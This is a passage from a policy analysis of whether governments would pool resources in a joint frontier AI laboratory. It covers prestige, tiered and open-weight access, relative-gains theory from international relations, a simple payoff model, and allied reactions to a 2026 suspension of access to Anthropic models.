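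Mathematics is unusually suitable for this kind of disclosure because readers can check a proof without access to the system that found it. OpenAI could therefore publish the result while keeping the model entirely private. Attribution is harder to check, because a valid proof doesn't show how much people helped, how many attempts failed, or how much the computing cost. Readers have to rely on OpenAI for that information. Mathematicians must also decide which of the theorems are worth having, because Lean cannot assess their value.

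A joint laboratory could publish mathematical proofs under the names of all its members while restricting access to its model and hiding its cyber research. This would create pooled prestige, and CERN's founders made a similar division when they kept the accelerator and left out the reactor. But Denmark could then share the credit for a famous theorem without its government ever having used the model, and the sceptic argues that governments would mind this.

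### Tiered access

Inside the laboratory, security conflicts with participation. Each extra person with access to the model's weights adds a risk of theft like the one at Urenco, but a member whose staff have no access will struggle to persuade anyone, including its own parliament, that it helped build the model. The Manhattan Project had the same problem when Klaus Fuchs, who went to Los Alamos with the British team, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The official in the WGBH interview admits that the British spies gave the Americans a fairly valid excuse for withholding information.

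The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiered access as the answer. The European laboratory it envisions would sort research programmes into two security tiers. Universities and other partners in many countries would usually run the lower-tier programmes. Upper-tier programmes, which could produce findings with military uses, would almost always stay in-house, with access only for the most trusted partners.

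Access to the finished models would depend on how dangerous they were. The laboratory would start by publishing its models' weights. If a model was too risky for that, qualified firms could license the weights in return for funding. For the most dangerous models, the laboratory would keep the weights to itself and only let customers send queries.

Each member could easily claim credit for its work in the lower tier. If a Portuguese university found a better way to test whether a model is reliable, it could publish the method, and a Portuguese minister could announce it. But the upper tier would produce the most capable models, along with most of the military and commercial power and probably most of the prestige. A country with no staff in that tier could claim credit only for its funding and its vote.

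Access would also shrink as the models improved. A member could hold its own copy of an early model but might only be able to query a later, more valuable one. Similarly, in 1946 the Americans were willing to discuss basic science with Britain, but not atomic plants.

Members of the proposed laboratory would have better protection than Britain had. Their representatives would approve major decisions about releasing models, with votes weighted partly by investment, and revenue from queries could pay for benefits to every member. The Centre for Future Generations also wants to found the laboratory under EU law, so that no single national parliament could cancel the others' access as Congress cancelled Britain's. The plan also names Britain, Switzerland and Canada as possible founding members, but their access might be less secure because they are outside the EU.

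The laboratory could strengthen each member's claim by admitting some of that member's security-cleared staff to the upper tier. It could publish their names even if it kept their work secret, and they would return home with skills that nobody could take away. This would not remove the risk of another spy like Fuchs, but the laboratory could reduce it by letting visiting staff work with the weights only on its own machines, with no way to copy them.

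### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights gives others access to it and also earns the developer credit, because anyone can run the model and judge how good it is. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, won worldwide attention this way in early 2025.

If a joint laboratory published its model's weights, every member would have its own copy, but countries that had paid nothing could use the model just as freely. The credit for building the model would still be a club good, although the model itself would not. Members would therefore be paying for recognition, jobs and expertise. Of all the possible arrangements, this one most resembles CERN and depends most on governments valuing pooled prestige.

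The laboratory could not control what others did with the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply and that licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, for example, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes. Developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

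For these reasons, Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. A joint laboratory that followed this advice could give away many useful models, but it would probably have to withhold the ones with the greatest military value. Its members would then argue again over who should have access to those models.

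## Winner-take-all competition and the value of a share

Governments can share the credit for a powerful AI model more easily than its military value, because much of that value lies in having something rivals lack. Italy and Denmark, for example, cannot both be ahead of each other in cyber warfare. If a joint laboratory gave every member its strongest model, each would have an advantage over outsiders but not over the other members.

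Some of a model's value to a country does not depend on being ahead of other countries. If Italian and Danish hospitals both use the model to read scans, neither country's patients are worse off. A government deciding whether to join a shared project therefore has to judge how much of what it wants from AI it would still get if the other members had the same model.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theory paper about two countries racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), represents the winner's advantage as a number from 0 to 1. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the advantage. If the advantage is 1, the loser gets nothing and the contest is strictly winner-take-all. If it is 0.2, the loser still gets 0.8 and has little reason to fear coming second.

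### Why a partner's gains can matter

A state's relative gains are how much more or less it gains than its partners or rivals. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that concern about relative gains often prevents cooperation. No world government protects states from one another, so each has to worry that a partner will grow stronger through cooperation and later use that strength against it. Grieco expected a state to refuse or leave an agreement if its partners were gaining more, even when it was gaining a lot itself.

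He put this in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, and W is its partner's. The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains, and U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap.

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) gives an example in which a state gains 25 from an agreement, its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7. The agreement is then worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, to the state, which barely accepts. If k were 1, the agreement would be worth −10, and the state would turn down a gain of 25 because its partner would gain 60. In general, the state accepts if its partner gains less than (1 + k)/k times as much as it does, which is about 2.4 times as much when k is 0.7 and 1.5 times when k is 2.

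If both sides gain equally, the gap disappears and k makes no difference. A joint AI laboratory that benefited France and Germany equally would give neither a relative-gains reason to refuse. But equal gains would be hard to arrange. A laboratory that relied on Mistral's engineers would probably help France more, and the German government might expect French companies to benefit long after the project had ended.

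Lieshout thinks the formula should also account for what happens to a state that refuses. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance that helps its ally far more than itself, while a state that would gain more than its partner will still refuse if it prefers things as they are. A Polish government that saw dependence on American companies as its only alternative might accept a laboratory that mainly benefited France.

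Lieshout also objects that the formula is more lenient than Grieco's own argument. If states refused every agreement that gave a partner more, they would refuse one that gave them 25 and the partner 60, but the formula predicts that they accept it when k is 0.7. This leniency may be an improvement, since governments do sign unequal agreements. One such agreement gave Deutsche Airbus a smaller share of the first Airbus than its French and British partners got.

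*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses almost the same formula for AI. A country's security is its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. Dividing Grieco's formula by 1 + k turns it into this one, with a rivalry coefficient of k/(1 + k), so a k of 0.7 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.41. The paper warns that a country which slows down to make its AI safer loses security if its rival does not slow down too. The formula also implies that if the United States gave a rival a copy of its best model, it would become less secure even though it kept its own copy.

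### Snidal's and Powell's replies

Grieco's argument is most convincing when there are only two states. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal agreed that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but argued that the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows.

A variation on Lieshout's example shows why. Suppose there are ten states, and each compares its gain with the average gain of the other nine. Two of them make the agreement that gives one 25 and the other 60, and the remaining eight get nothing. The state that gains 25 falls behind its partner but moves ahead of the eight outsiders. The other nine states gain 6.7 on average, which puts it 18.3 above the average. With k still at 0.7, the agreement is worth 37.8 to that state instead of 0.5.

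Snidal allowed that relative gains could still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states matter much more than the rest. Frontier AI fits that description. The United States and China watch each other closely, so an average that weighted Denmark and China equally would poorly reflect American concerns. A European laboratory is closer to Snidal's case with many states, because its members would mostly be trying to catch up with outsiders.

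Other scholars disputed Snidal's result. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it, and Snidal replied with a further proof that did not need them. Mosher (2003) later argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System* that the result still depended on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. Adding members also has a practical disadvantage because, as Lieshout points out, states cooperate more easily in a group small enough to notice when a member fails to do its part. In a laboratory with 27 members, states might worry less about relative gains and more about cheating.

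Robert Powell questioned whether k should be a fixed feature of a state. His *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explained a state's concern for relative gains by its circumstances instead of its preferences. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares this with how economists assume that a company always wants to maximise profit, and use the market it is in to explain why it behaves differently as a monopolist than as a competitor.

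For states, the most important circumstance is whether one might use force against the other. If a partner could gain from attacking, its gains now could make it more dangerous later. If fighting would be too damaging to consider, a state can ignore its partner's gains and concentrate on its own. France worried about German recovery in 1950 but does not expect a German invasion now, so its k towards Germany should be much lower. The United States and China, however, still plan for a possible war over Taiwan.

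Force can also weaken the usual argument that states cooperate because they will meet again. The blog post illustrates this argument with a game in which each side loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if neither does, so over three rounds each loses 3 with cooperation and 15 without it. But if one side can eliminate the other in the first round, the prospect of later rounds no longer gives it a reason to cooperate. A permanent lead in AI could have a similar effect, because the leader would no longer need its former partners.

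Even governments that never expect to fight may care about relative strength. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states whose arms also influence how they settle other disputes. If AI capability works the same way, a European government could fear that an American lead would weaken its position in trade negotiations.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a reason to expect k to be higher for AI than for airliners. It argues that states guard their relative power for safety rather than dominance, and that AI could become a source of both economic competitiveness and military superiority. *AI Sovereignty* is more conditional. It says that arms races might follow if governments start basing decisions on their adversaries' relative AI power, and that one competitor might then try to stop another from improving.

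### A simple model of the choice

The following model compares joining a project with building alone or renting, which none of these theories does directly. Its numbers are invented, so it can show which quantities matter but not what any real government would decide.

Going alone pays q(R + P) − c.

Joining pays Q(sR + fP) − c/n.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Strategic value of success | 100 |
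| P | Credit for success | 10 |
| c | Cost of the project | 20 |
| n | Number of members | 10 |
| q | Chance of success alone | 0.5 for a leader, 0.02 for a middle power |
| Q | Chance that the joint project succeeds | 0.7 |
| s | Share of R guaranteed to a member | 0.1 |
| f | Fraction of the credit each member enjoys | 0.6 |

Credit and a strategic lead differ in s and f. If ten members each get a tenth of the strategic value, their shares add up to what a single country would have had. But if each member enjoys 0.6 of the credit a single country would have had, the group's total is six times that country's.

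Joining is worth 0.7 × (10 + 6) − 2 = 9.2, while going alone is worth 0.5 × 110 − 20 = 35 to a leader. To match that, the joint project would have to guarantee the leader a share of about 0.47. This would leave the other nine members with about 0.06 each, and joining would then be worth only 6.3 to them.

A middle power that goes alone has an expected payoff of 0.02 × 110 − 20 = −17.8, so it should not build a frontier model. Its realistic alternative to joining is to rent access to a leader's model. If access is worth 15 and costs 5, renting yields 10, slightly more than joining. But the supplier or its government might cut it off. With a 20% risk of losing access after paying, renting yields an expected 7, and joining is better. A risk of just over 5% makes the two equal.

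All this assumes the share is guaranteed. If s is 0, joining yields only 2.2, all from credit, and even risky renting is better. Iran's stake in Eurodif turned out to be a share of this kind.

### When credit changes the decision

If P doubles to 20, joining is worth 13.4, and the middle power prefers it even to renting without any risk. Raising P from 10 to 12 would be enough. Credit can therefore tip a close decision, which counts in favour of pooled prestige.

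Doubling P does not persuade the leader to join. Going alone is then worth 40 to the leader, and the share it needs to join rises slightly, to 0.48. The leader has a 0.5 chance of winning all the credit alone, while the joint project gives it a 0.7 chance of getting 0.6 of the credit, which is worth only 0.42 of the total on average. So the more prestige frontier AI carries, the less this leader wants to join. Britain's attitude to a European fusion laboratory in 1958 was similar.

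Even if every member received full credit, a leader with a tenth of the strategic value would join only if P were above 125, which means it would have to value credit more than security and wealth combined.

Lowering the strategic value has a much larger effect. If R falls below 40, the leader prefers a tenth of the joint project to going alone. At 20, the leader loses 5 by going alone and gains 3.6 by joining. Without the credit, joining would lose it 0.6, so the joint project is worth having only because of the credit. CERN, with its expensive machines and little military value, is closest to this version of the model, although its members also got accelerators and training, which the model leaves out.

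A leader less confident of success would need a smaller share. If it put its chance at 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would need only about 0.15. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* assumes the frontrunner's chance depends on its lead divided by the uncertainty of the technology. Its chance is 50% with no lead and 73% with a lead as large as the uncertainty. If the uncertainty then triples, its chance falls to 58%. Leaders should therefore be more willing to pool when nobody knows which research approach will work.

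A leader that joined would also improve the project. Suppose its engineers and chips raised Q to 0.9. It would then need a share of about 0.35, and each of the other nine would get 9.9 from joining, almost as much as from renting without risk. A bargain might be possible on those terms, but the result would look more like an American project with partners than a union of equals.

Racing may also be dangerous for the winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* considers the case where the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the benefit of winning, and concludes that self-interest could in that case lead countries to a moratorium. Adding this risk to the choice model would lower the value of going alone. It would also lower the value of joining, unless the joint laboratory was more careful.

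Members might still be tempted to run a secret national project alongside the joint one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using features of AI chips to support agreements, compares defection with continued cooperation, which it values at 1. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the others notice quickly, the defector has about an even chance of winning, and defection is worth 0.9, less than cooperation. If the defector can build a lead first and raise its chance to 80%, defection is worth 1.44. So the members' ability to detect a secret project could matter more than how they divide the credit.

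The choice model's most doubtful assumption is that the members' shares of R add up to 1. They could add up to more if much of an AI model's value came from ordinary use, because software can be copied. If every member could get half of R, joining would be worth 37.2, and even the leader would prefer it to going alone. Whether that is possible depends on how much of AI's value goes to whoever is first.

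### Could AI research make a lead decisive?

The main argument that AI is winner-take-all is based on the use of AI in AI research. A developer with the best model can use it to write code, run experiments and design the next model. The next model is better at this work, so progress speeds up. The first developer to start this process might get so far ahead that nobody catches up.

The last step needs more support than it usually gets. Suppose two developers follow the same path, six months apart. The follower speeds up when it reaches the point where the leader did, so the gap stays at six months. But the faster progress is, the larger the difference in capability those six months produce. If capability on some measure doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

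A six-month lead could matter much more to a government if it gave one army a system that could break into most of its rival's networks. The leader might also use the time to make its lead permanent, for example by buying up the supply of chips or sabotaging its rival's data centres.

The gap in months could also change. It would grow if the leader had more computing power or stopped selling access to models that rivals could learn from. It would shrink if rivals stole the model, hired its designers or trained their own systems on its answers.

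Physical limits might slow the process. AI researchers need computers for their experiments, and a factory for advanced chips takes years to build. If computing power is the main constraint, a million additional AI researchers would mostly wait for the same machines. One of the main uncertainties in this argument is how far better ideas can make up for a shortage of chips.

### Evidence from followers

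So far, followers have caught up fairly quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google took about a year to produce clear equals. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed at a similar level on many tests. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that complied with American export controls.

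Customers may not need the best model either. AI Frontiers argues that governments will have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips if open models close behind the leaders are good enough for most business and for core military tasks such as intelligence and logistics. Commenters on the newsletter Silicon Continent expect most customers to settle for older, cheaper models, which would force the leading companies to keep spending just to stay ahead. On this view, the lasting profits go to chip suppliers and to firms that help customers use AI.

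One commenter, who claims to have co-written a proposal for a CERN for AI, disagrees about the open models. The commenter says that Chinese developers have reported inflated results and that independent tests show the gap widening, citing a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from May 2026. An online comment is weak evidence, but the commenter also reports having moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier, despite having supported it.

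Gupta and Reddie offer better evidence that the developer of the largest model does not capture all the military value. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is designed to train a system to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A government could build useful weapons of this kind without a frontier laboratory.

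Recognising a ship is a narrow task that a specialised model can do well. Finding unknown flaws in many kinds of software seems to benefit more from general ability, and Anthropic and OpenAI restricted Mythos Preview and Astra because of the models' cyber capabilities. The winner's advantage may therefore be small for drones and large for cyber operations, so a government could reasonably want to share its AI for drones but keep its AI for cyber operations to itself.

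American policy has not consistently treated AI as winner-take-all. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others should have been very reluctant to allow those sales. Gupta and Reddie attribute the decision to commercial interests and competitiveness, so it may show only that the people worried about a decisive lead lost the argument.

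### Why past turnover cannot settle the question

The lead in AI has changed hands often, which is good evidence against the claim that whoever was ahead in 2023 had already won. It is much weaker evidence about the future, partly because the best-known changes have been between American companies. The United States loses nothing when Anthropic overtakes OpenAI. A European government interested in its own position should look at how long American companies as a group have been ahead of everyone else, and that lead has hardly changed hands.

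The record also covers a period when people did most AI research. A steady gap of several months would look the same in the data whether it gave the leader a slightly better chatbot or a decisive military advantage. If AI-driven research made the gap matter more, past changes of leader would not have shown this in advance.

Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from one, so a table of released models would have understated what the company could do. If developers start using their best systems internally for longer before selling them, followers could seem closer to the leaders than they are.

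It would be more useful to know whether the gap in months grows as developers hand more of their research to AI, and whether followers with fewer chips can still close it. Governments may have to decide before they know this, and a leader can have reason to refuse a joint project without being sure that AI is winner-take-all. If the leader sees a 20% chance that R is 400 and an 80% chance that R is only 20, the expected value of R is 96, almost the same as in the original example. Going alone is then worth 33 to the leader and joining is worth about 9, even though it thinks a decisive prize is unlikely.

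## What governments want from frontier AI: security, wealth or status

Whether credit could draw a government into a joint AI project depends on how much that government values credit compared with security and wealth. The sceptic's fourth premise is that security and wealth matter most to governments. Nobody has measured this for AI, but scholars have long argued over a similar question about nuclear weapons.

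### Why states built the bomb

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Sagan (1996) compared three explanations and called the usual view, that states build these weapons because they feel threatened, "dangerously inadequate".

The security explanation is that a state builds a bomb when it cannot count on an ally for protection against a rival that has one or may soon get one. The domestic explanation is that a state builds one because groups within it gain from the programme, such as nuclear scientists, parts of the armed forces and politicians who need a popular success. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, when Indira Gandhi's government was in trouble at home, ten years after China's first test. Sagan thought fear of China alone could not easily explain the long delay.

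His third explanation is about norms. In South Asian Voices' summary, a state may build weapons, or refuse to, because the choice symbolises its modernity and identity. France fits this explanation fairly well, since several of its neighbours faced the same Soviet threat and did not build a bomb.

The sources of a state's prestige can also change. In the 1960s a nuclear test put a country in a small, prestigious group. By the 1990s most countries had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Ukraine could win acceptance by giving up the Soviet weapons on its territory. The desire for prestige would favour pooling if governments came to admire joint AI laboratories more than national ones, but at present most of the admiration goes to whoever has the best model.

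Farago (2025) defends the security explanation in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*. He compares several countries' decisions to seek or abandon nuclear weapons and finds that domestic politics and norms mattered, but that security concerns shaped both. On his view, a politician can win votes by pursuing nuclear weapons because voters fear a foreign threat. Similarly, speeches about national greatness in AI may be popular because people worry about depending on other countries.

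### What sharing does to prestige

Research on status gives several reasons to expect that some of a project's prestige disappears when countries share it.

O'Neill's definition of prestige in *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* suggests one reason pooled prestige may not transfer to strategic AI. A state has prestige when members of a group generally believe it has some desirable quality, and this belief gives it perceived power in the group. For AI, that quality would be the ability to build a frontier model. If ten countries including Portugal built one together, outsiders would learn what the ten can do jointly but not much about what Portugal can do alone, so Portugal would get some of the recognition but less of the perceived power.

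Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) compares states to rich consumers who buy expensive things partly because they are expensive. An aircraft carrier impresses people even if the navy has little use for it. Sharing the cost weakens this effect, because each country shows only that it can afford its share.

In *Fighting for Status* (2017), Jonathan Renshon finds that states compare themselves with a group of peers, and that those ranked lower than they think they deserve are more likely to start conflicts. The appeal of pooled prestige to France therefore depends on whether France compares itself with Germany or the United States.

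Leading powers have their own reason not to share credit. Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon's *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (2018) explains the Apollo programme, and the treasure fleets of fifteenth-century China, as attempts by dominant powers to protect their position. If that is right, the United States would be least willing to share credit when China is close behind. President Kennedy did propose in 1963 that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, but nothing came of it.

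The most encouraging work for supporters of pooling is *Status Seekers* (2010), by Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko. They describe three options for a state unhappy with its rank. It can imitate the leading states to join their group, try to beat them at what they do best, or seek distinction in something else. A European laboratory could take the last option and become known for reliable AI instead of the most capable AI. Abecassis and colleagues suggest something like this when they write of leading through "ethical stewardship" and argue that high-value industries want AI they can control and trust. But this strategy earns status only if other countries admire reliability.

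### What each motive predicts

A government that wants security, wealth and status from frontier AI will usually say so, which makes its motives hard to separate. They are easier to tell apart when it has to give up one of the three to get another.

| Main motive | Should accept | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A visible role with little control | An anonymous role in a secret project |
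| Security | An anonymous role with access that nobody can cut off | A famous role in a project whose host can switch off the model |
| Wealth | Revenue, companies and skilled jobs at home | A laboratory abroad that buys everything from other countries |

The Multilateral Force was the kind of offer a government seeking status should accept, and West Germany was interested. Urenco is obscure, but its vetoes and guaranteed supply make it a better fit for a government seeking security, while Airbus mostly offered wealth.

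These predictions leave out Sagan's domestic explanation. A minister may want a laboratory mainly because a research lobby is asking for it, or because an election is coming. A joint project can satisfy such a minister if it opens an office in the right city. It is less likely to satisfy a national AI company that expected the whole budget.

### The suspension of Fable 5

American allies' reactions to suddenly losing access to two of the best AI models in June 2026 are some of the best evidence of what they want from frontier AI. On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 earlier that week as a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with safeguards for general use.

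Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both affected models for everyone but kept its other models running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

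Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique it reviewed exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Commerce Department did withdraw the order within three weeks.

The order made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the affected countries, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in infrastructure such as power and water systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.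 The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked Washington for an exemption but did not get one.

Access came back in stages. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence about two weeks after the order. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter and reports that the controls lasted 18 days. Users began to get Fable 5 back on 1 July, but Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). So foreign hospitals and power companies did not immediately get the stronger model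 when the legal restriction ended.

### What the allies asked for

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order and mostly asked for access. Newsday (2026) reported that President Macron made what he called a forceful plea to the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest that "our citizens and companies can safely use the best AI models", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and a guest at the summit, wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to protect critical infrastructure.

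Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, saw the episode as proof of the danger of relying on a few American companies. Yet Canada also supported a proposal by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. This support makes more sense if Canada mainly wanted to keep its access to American AI, because a government that mainly wanted recognition as an AI power would probably have been less keen to join a coalition led by another country.

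All this fits the security prediction, though a government that has just lost access will naturally ask for it back. The requests show that access mattered to these governments, but not how much any of them would pay for a frontier model of its own.

Europe also showed signs of hurt pride. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, challenged reporters to find "a more trusted partner than Europe". Brussels had been preparing to join an American alliance on AI chips and critical minerals when Washington treated it like everyone else.

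The main proposal at the summit would have addressed both complaints. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports, citing diplomatic sources, that a "trusted partners" scheme would exempt selected countries or companies from the ban. Being a trusted partner would be a mark of status as well as a means of access, much as a part in a nuclear fleet was for West Germany. But as Clubic points out, Washington would decide who qualified and could withdraw the designation at any time. Governments seeking security should want a firmer guarantee than that, though those seeking status might accept it. The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme, so no government had to decide whether to accept those terms.

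### Leicht's argument for owning a frontier system

In *The Moonshot*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) argues that the US government wanted to shut down Fable 5 for domestic cybersecurity reasons and chose export controls because they were the quickest way to do it. He thinks the allies were wrong to assume that the order was about them, and that the harm to them was a side effect officials had not seriously considered.

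Later testimony is consistent with this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a review might have let the State Department raise the allies' interests. But officials can consider allies without a formal review, so the testimony doesn't prove they failed to.

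An accidental cut-off is in some ways more worrying for an ally than a deliberate one. An ally can try to negotiate or change its behaviour if Washington is punishing it, but it can do much less about a decision that has nothing to do with it.

Leicht builds on this to set out the case for owning a frontier system. If the United States is too unpredictable to rely on, and the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, then a country without its own system is at the mercy of those who have one. Any reasonable government should therefore build one, whatever the cost. Leicht says that critics, including himself, accept this logic but dispute the premises, though he thinks the evidence for both is growing.

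The Fable episode supports Leicht's first premise much better than the second. It showed that allies can lose access to a leading American model overnight. But during the 18 days without the best model, they still had Anthropic's older models and other companies' models, and reports from the time describe alarm more than measurable damage. The second premise would be much easier to believe if the loss had crippled a country's defences. A longer suspension, or one that covered every American company, might have done far more harm.

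No middle power could pay for such a project alone, so Leicht proposes a coalition. The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe would bring money and industry, Canada would bring researchers, and Canada and Australia could host data centres. His argument does not depend on governments wanting credit. If he is right, a joint frontier project could attract governments that care only about security but could not get it alone.

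Security concerns could also keep governments from joining. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American protection. He expects the United States to pressure members through trade and defence, or to tempt one away with data centres and an exemption from export controls. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a way they cannot easily reverse. He admits that some readers will take the essay as a plan, and others as proof that the plan could never work.

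### What European plans and budgets suggest

Months before the Fable order, Abecassis and colleagues warned that countries without frontier models would have to choose between dependency and weakness. A dependent country uses American or Chinese AI, and the supplier can copy its data, raise prices or cut it off. A country that avoids foreign AI falls behind in productivity, science and military power. A country could instead use open models, but Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to stop the release of the most capable ones.

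Both risks concern security and wealth. The blueprint's thesis lists sovereignty, democratic values, growth, innovation and national security as reasons to build a joint model, but leaves out prestige. The blueprint was written to persuade governments, so the list is better evidence of which reasons were expected to persuade ministers than of what ministers privately want.

The September 2026 report *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, whose authors include the economist Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager, a former executive vice-president of the European Commission, gives similar reasons. It calls for Europe to commit €100 billion to data centres and attract another €1.5 trillion from private investors, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 5% to 15% by 2030, according to Tech.eu. The report expects the data centres to help Europe get access to frontier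 models, and it proposes an alliance of member states to secure AI supply chains. Vestager warns that Europeans will have fewer means to cope with AI if the value is created outside Europe. A plan aimed at status would probably have centred on a famous European model. But the report is the work of outside experts, and Vestager complains that governments are either "not taking AI seriously or are focusing on other priorities".

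On 2 December 2026, the day seven governments launched the European Future AI Initiative, several European leaders met eight large companies in Paris. Von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should therefore invest where dependence was most dangerous, which is close to a pure security argument. Macron said that Europe could win the race and wanted to, which sounds more like status. The French presidency claimed that the companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. Boursorama (2026) reports all three statements, so the same summit can be cited as evidence that Europe wants security, status or wealth.

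The projects are mostly industrial. Mistral and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, plan to build computing capacity, while BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan chip design centres. Other projects would use AI to design cars and aircraft. The projects would bring business and skills to Europe and reduce some of its dependence on others, but few would attract attention abroad. French and German intelligence agencies, which have little use for public recognition, have also turned to European AI suppliers, according to The News International.

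The budgets are harder to reconcile with the speeches. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading AI computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, compared with the €1 billion or more announced for the whole European Future AI Initiative. A government that believed Leicht's premises should be spending far more. Bertuzzi reports that European capitals still disagree about how far to go and how much to pay.

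These governments may be spending little because they expect a frontier project to fail, in which case a small budget is weak evidence of how much they value success. Or they may not yet see much strategic value in owning a frontier model, whatever they say in speeches. That would strengthen the case for pooled prestige, since credit matters more when the strategic stakes are low, but such a government might also be content to pay for access to someone else's model.

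### National models in India and South Korea

India and South Korea both pay for national AI models, and their choices fit more than one motive.

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years. The largest share was for computing power, and the rest was for start-ups, data, training and other programs. This looks like a plan to increase wealth. In January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, India's technology minister announced that the country would build its own foundation model. The timing suggests wounded pride, but DeepSeek had also shown that a good model could cost less than people thought, which would interest a government whatever its motive.

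In April 2025 the government chose a start-up, Sarvam, to build the model. The next month Sarvam released a different one, Sarvam-M, which it had adapted from a Mistral model to work better in Indian languages. Few people downloaded it at first, and critics asked what it was for. In February 2026 the company presented larger models, trained from scratch, at an international AI summit hosted by India, which gave it a chance to win both recognition and customers.

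In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete for public support and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. That target makes sense for a country that wants a good model nobody can take away, but not for one that wants to be first. Frazier mentions the wish to be among the top three AI powers, which is explicitly about rank.

In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, from the competition. Naver's model used a component from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the judges decided the model was not independent enough. Pride could explain the decision. A downloaded component keeps working even if its maker becomes hostile, so the rule protects less against a cut-off than it seems to. But the government may have worried about hidden flaws,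 or wanted engineers who could build the next model without foreign help.

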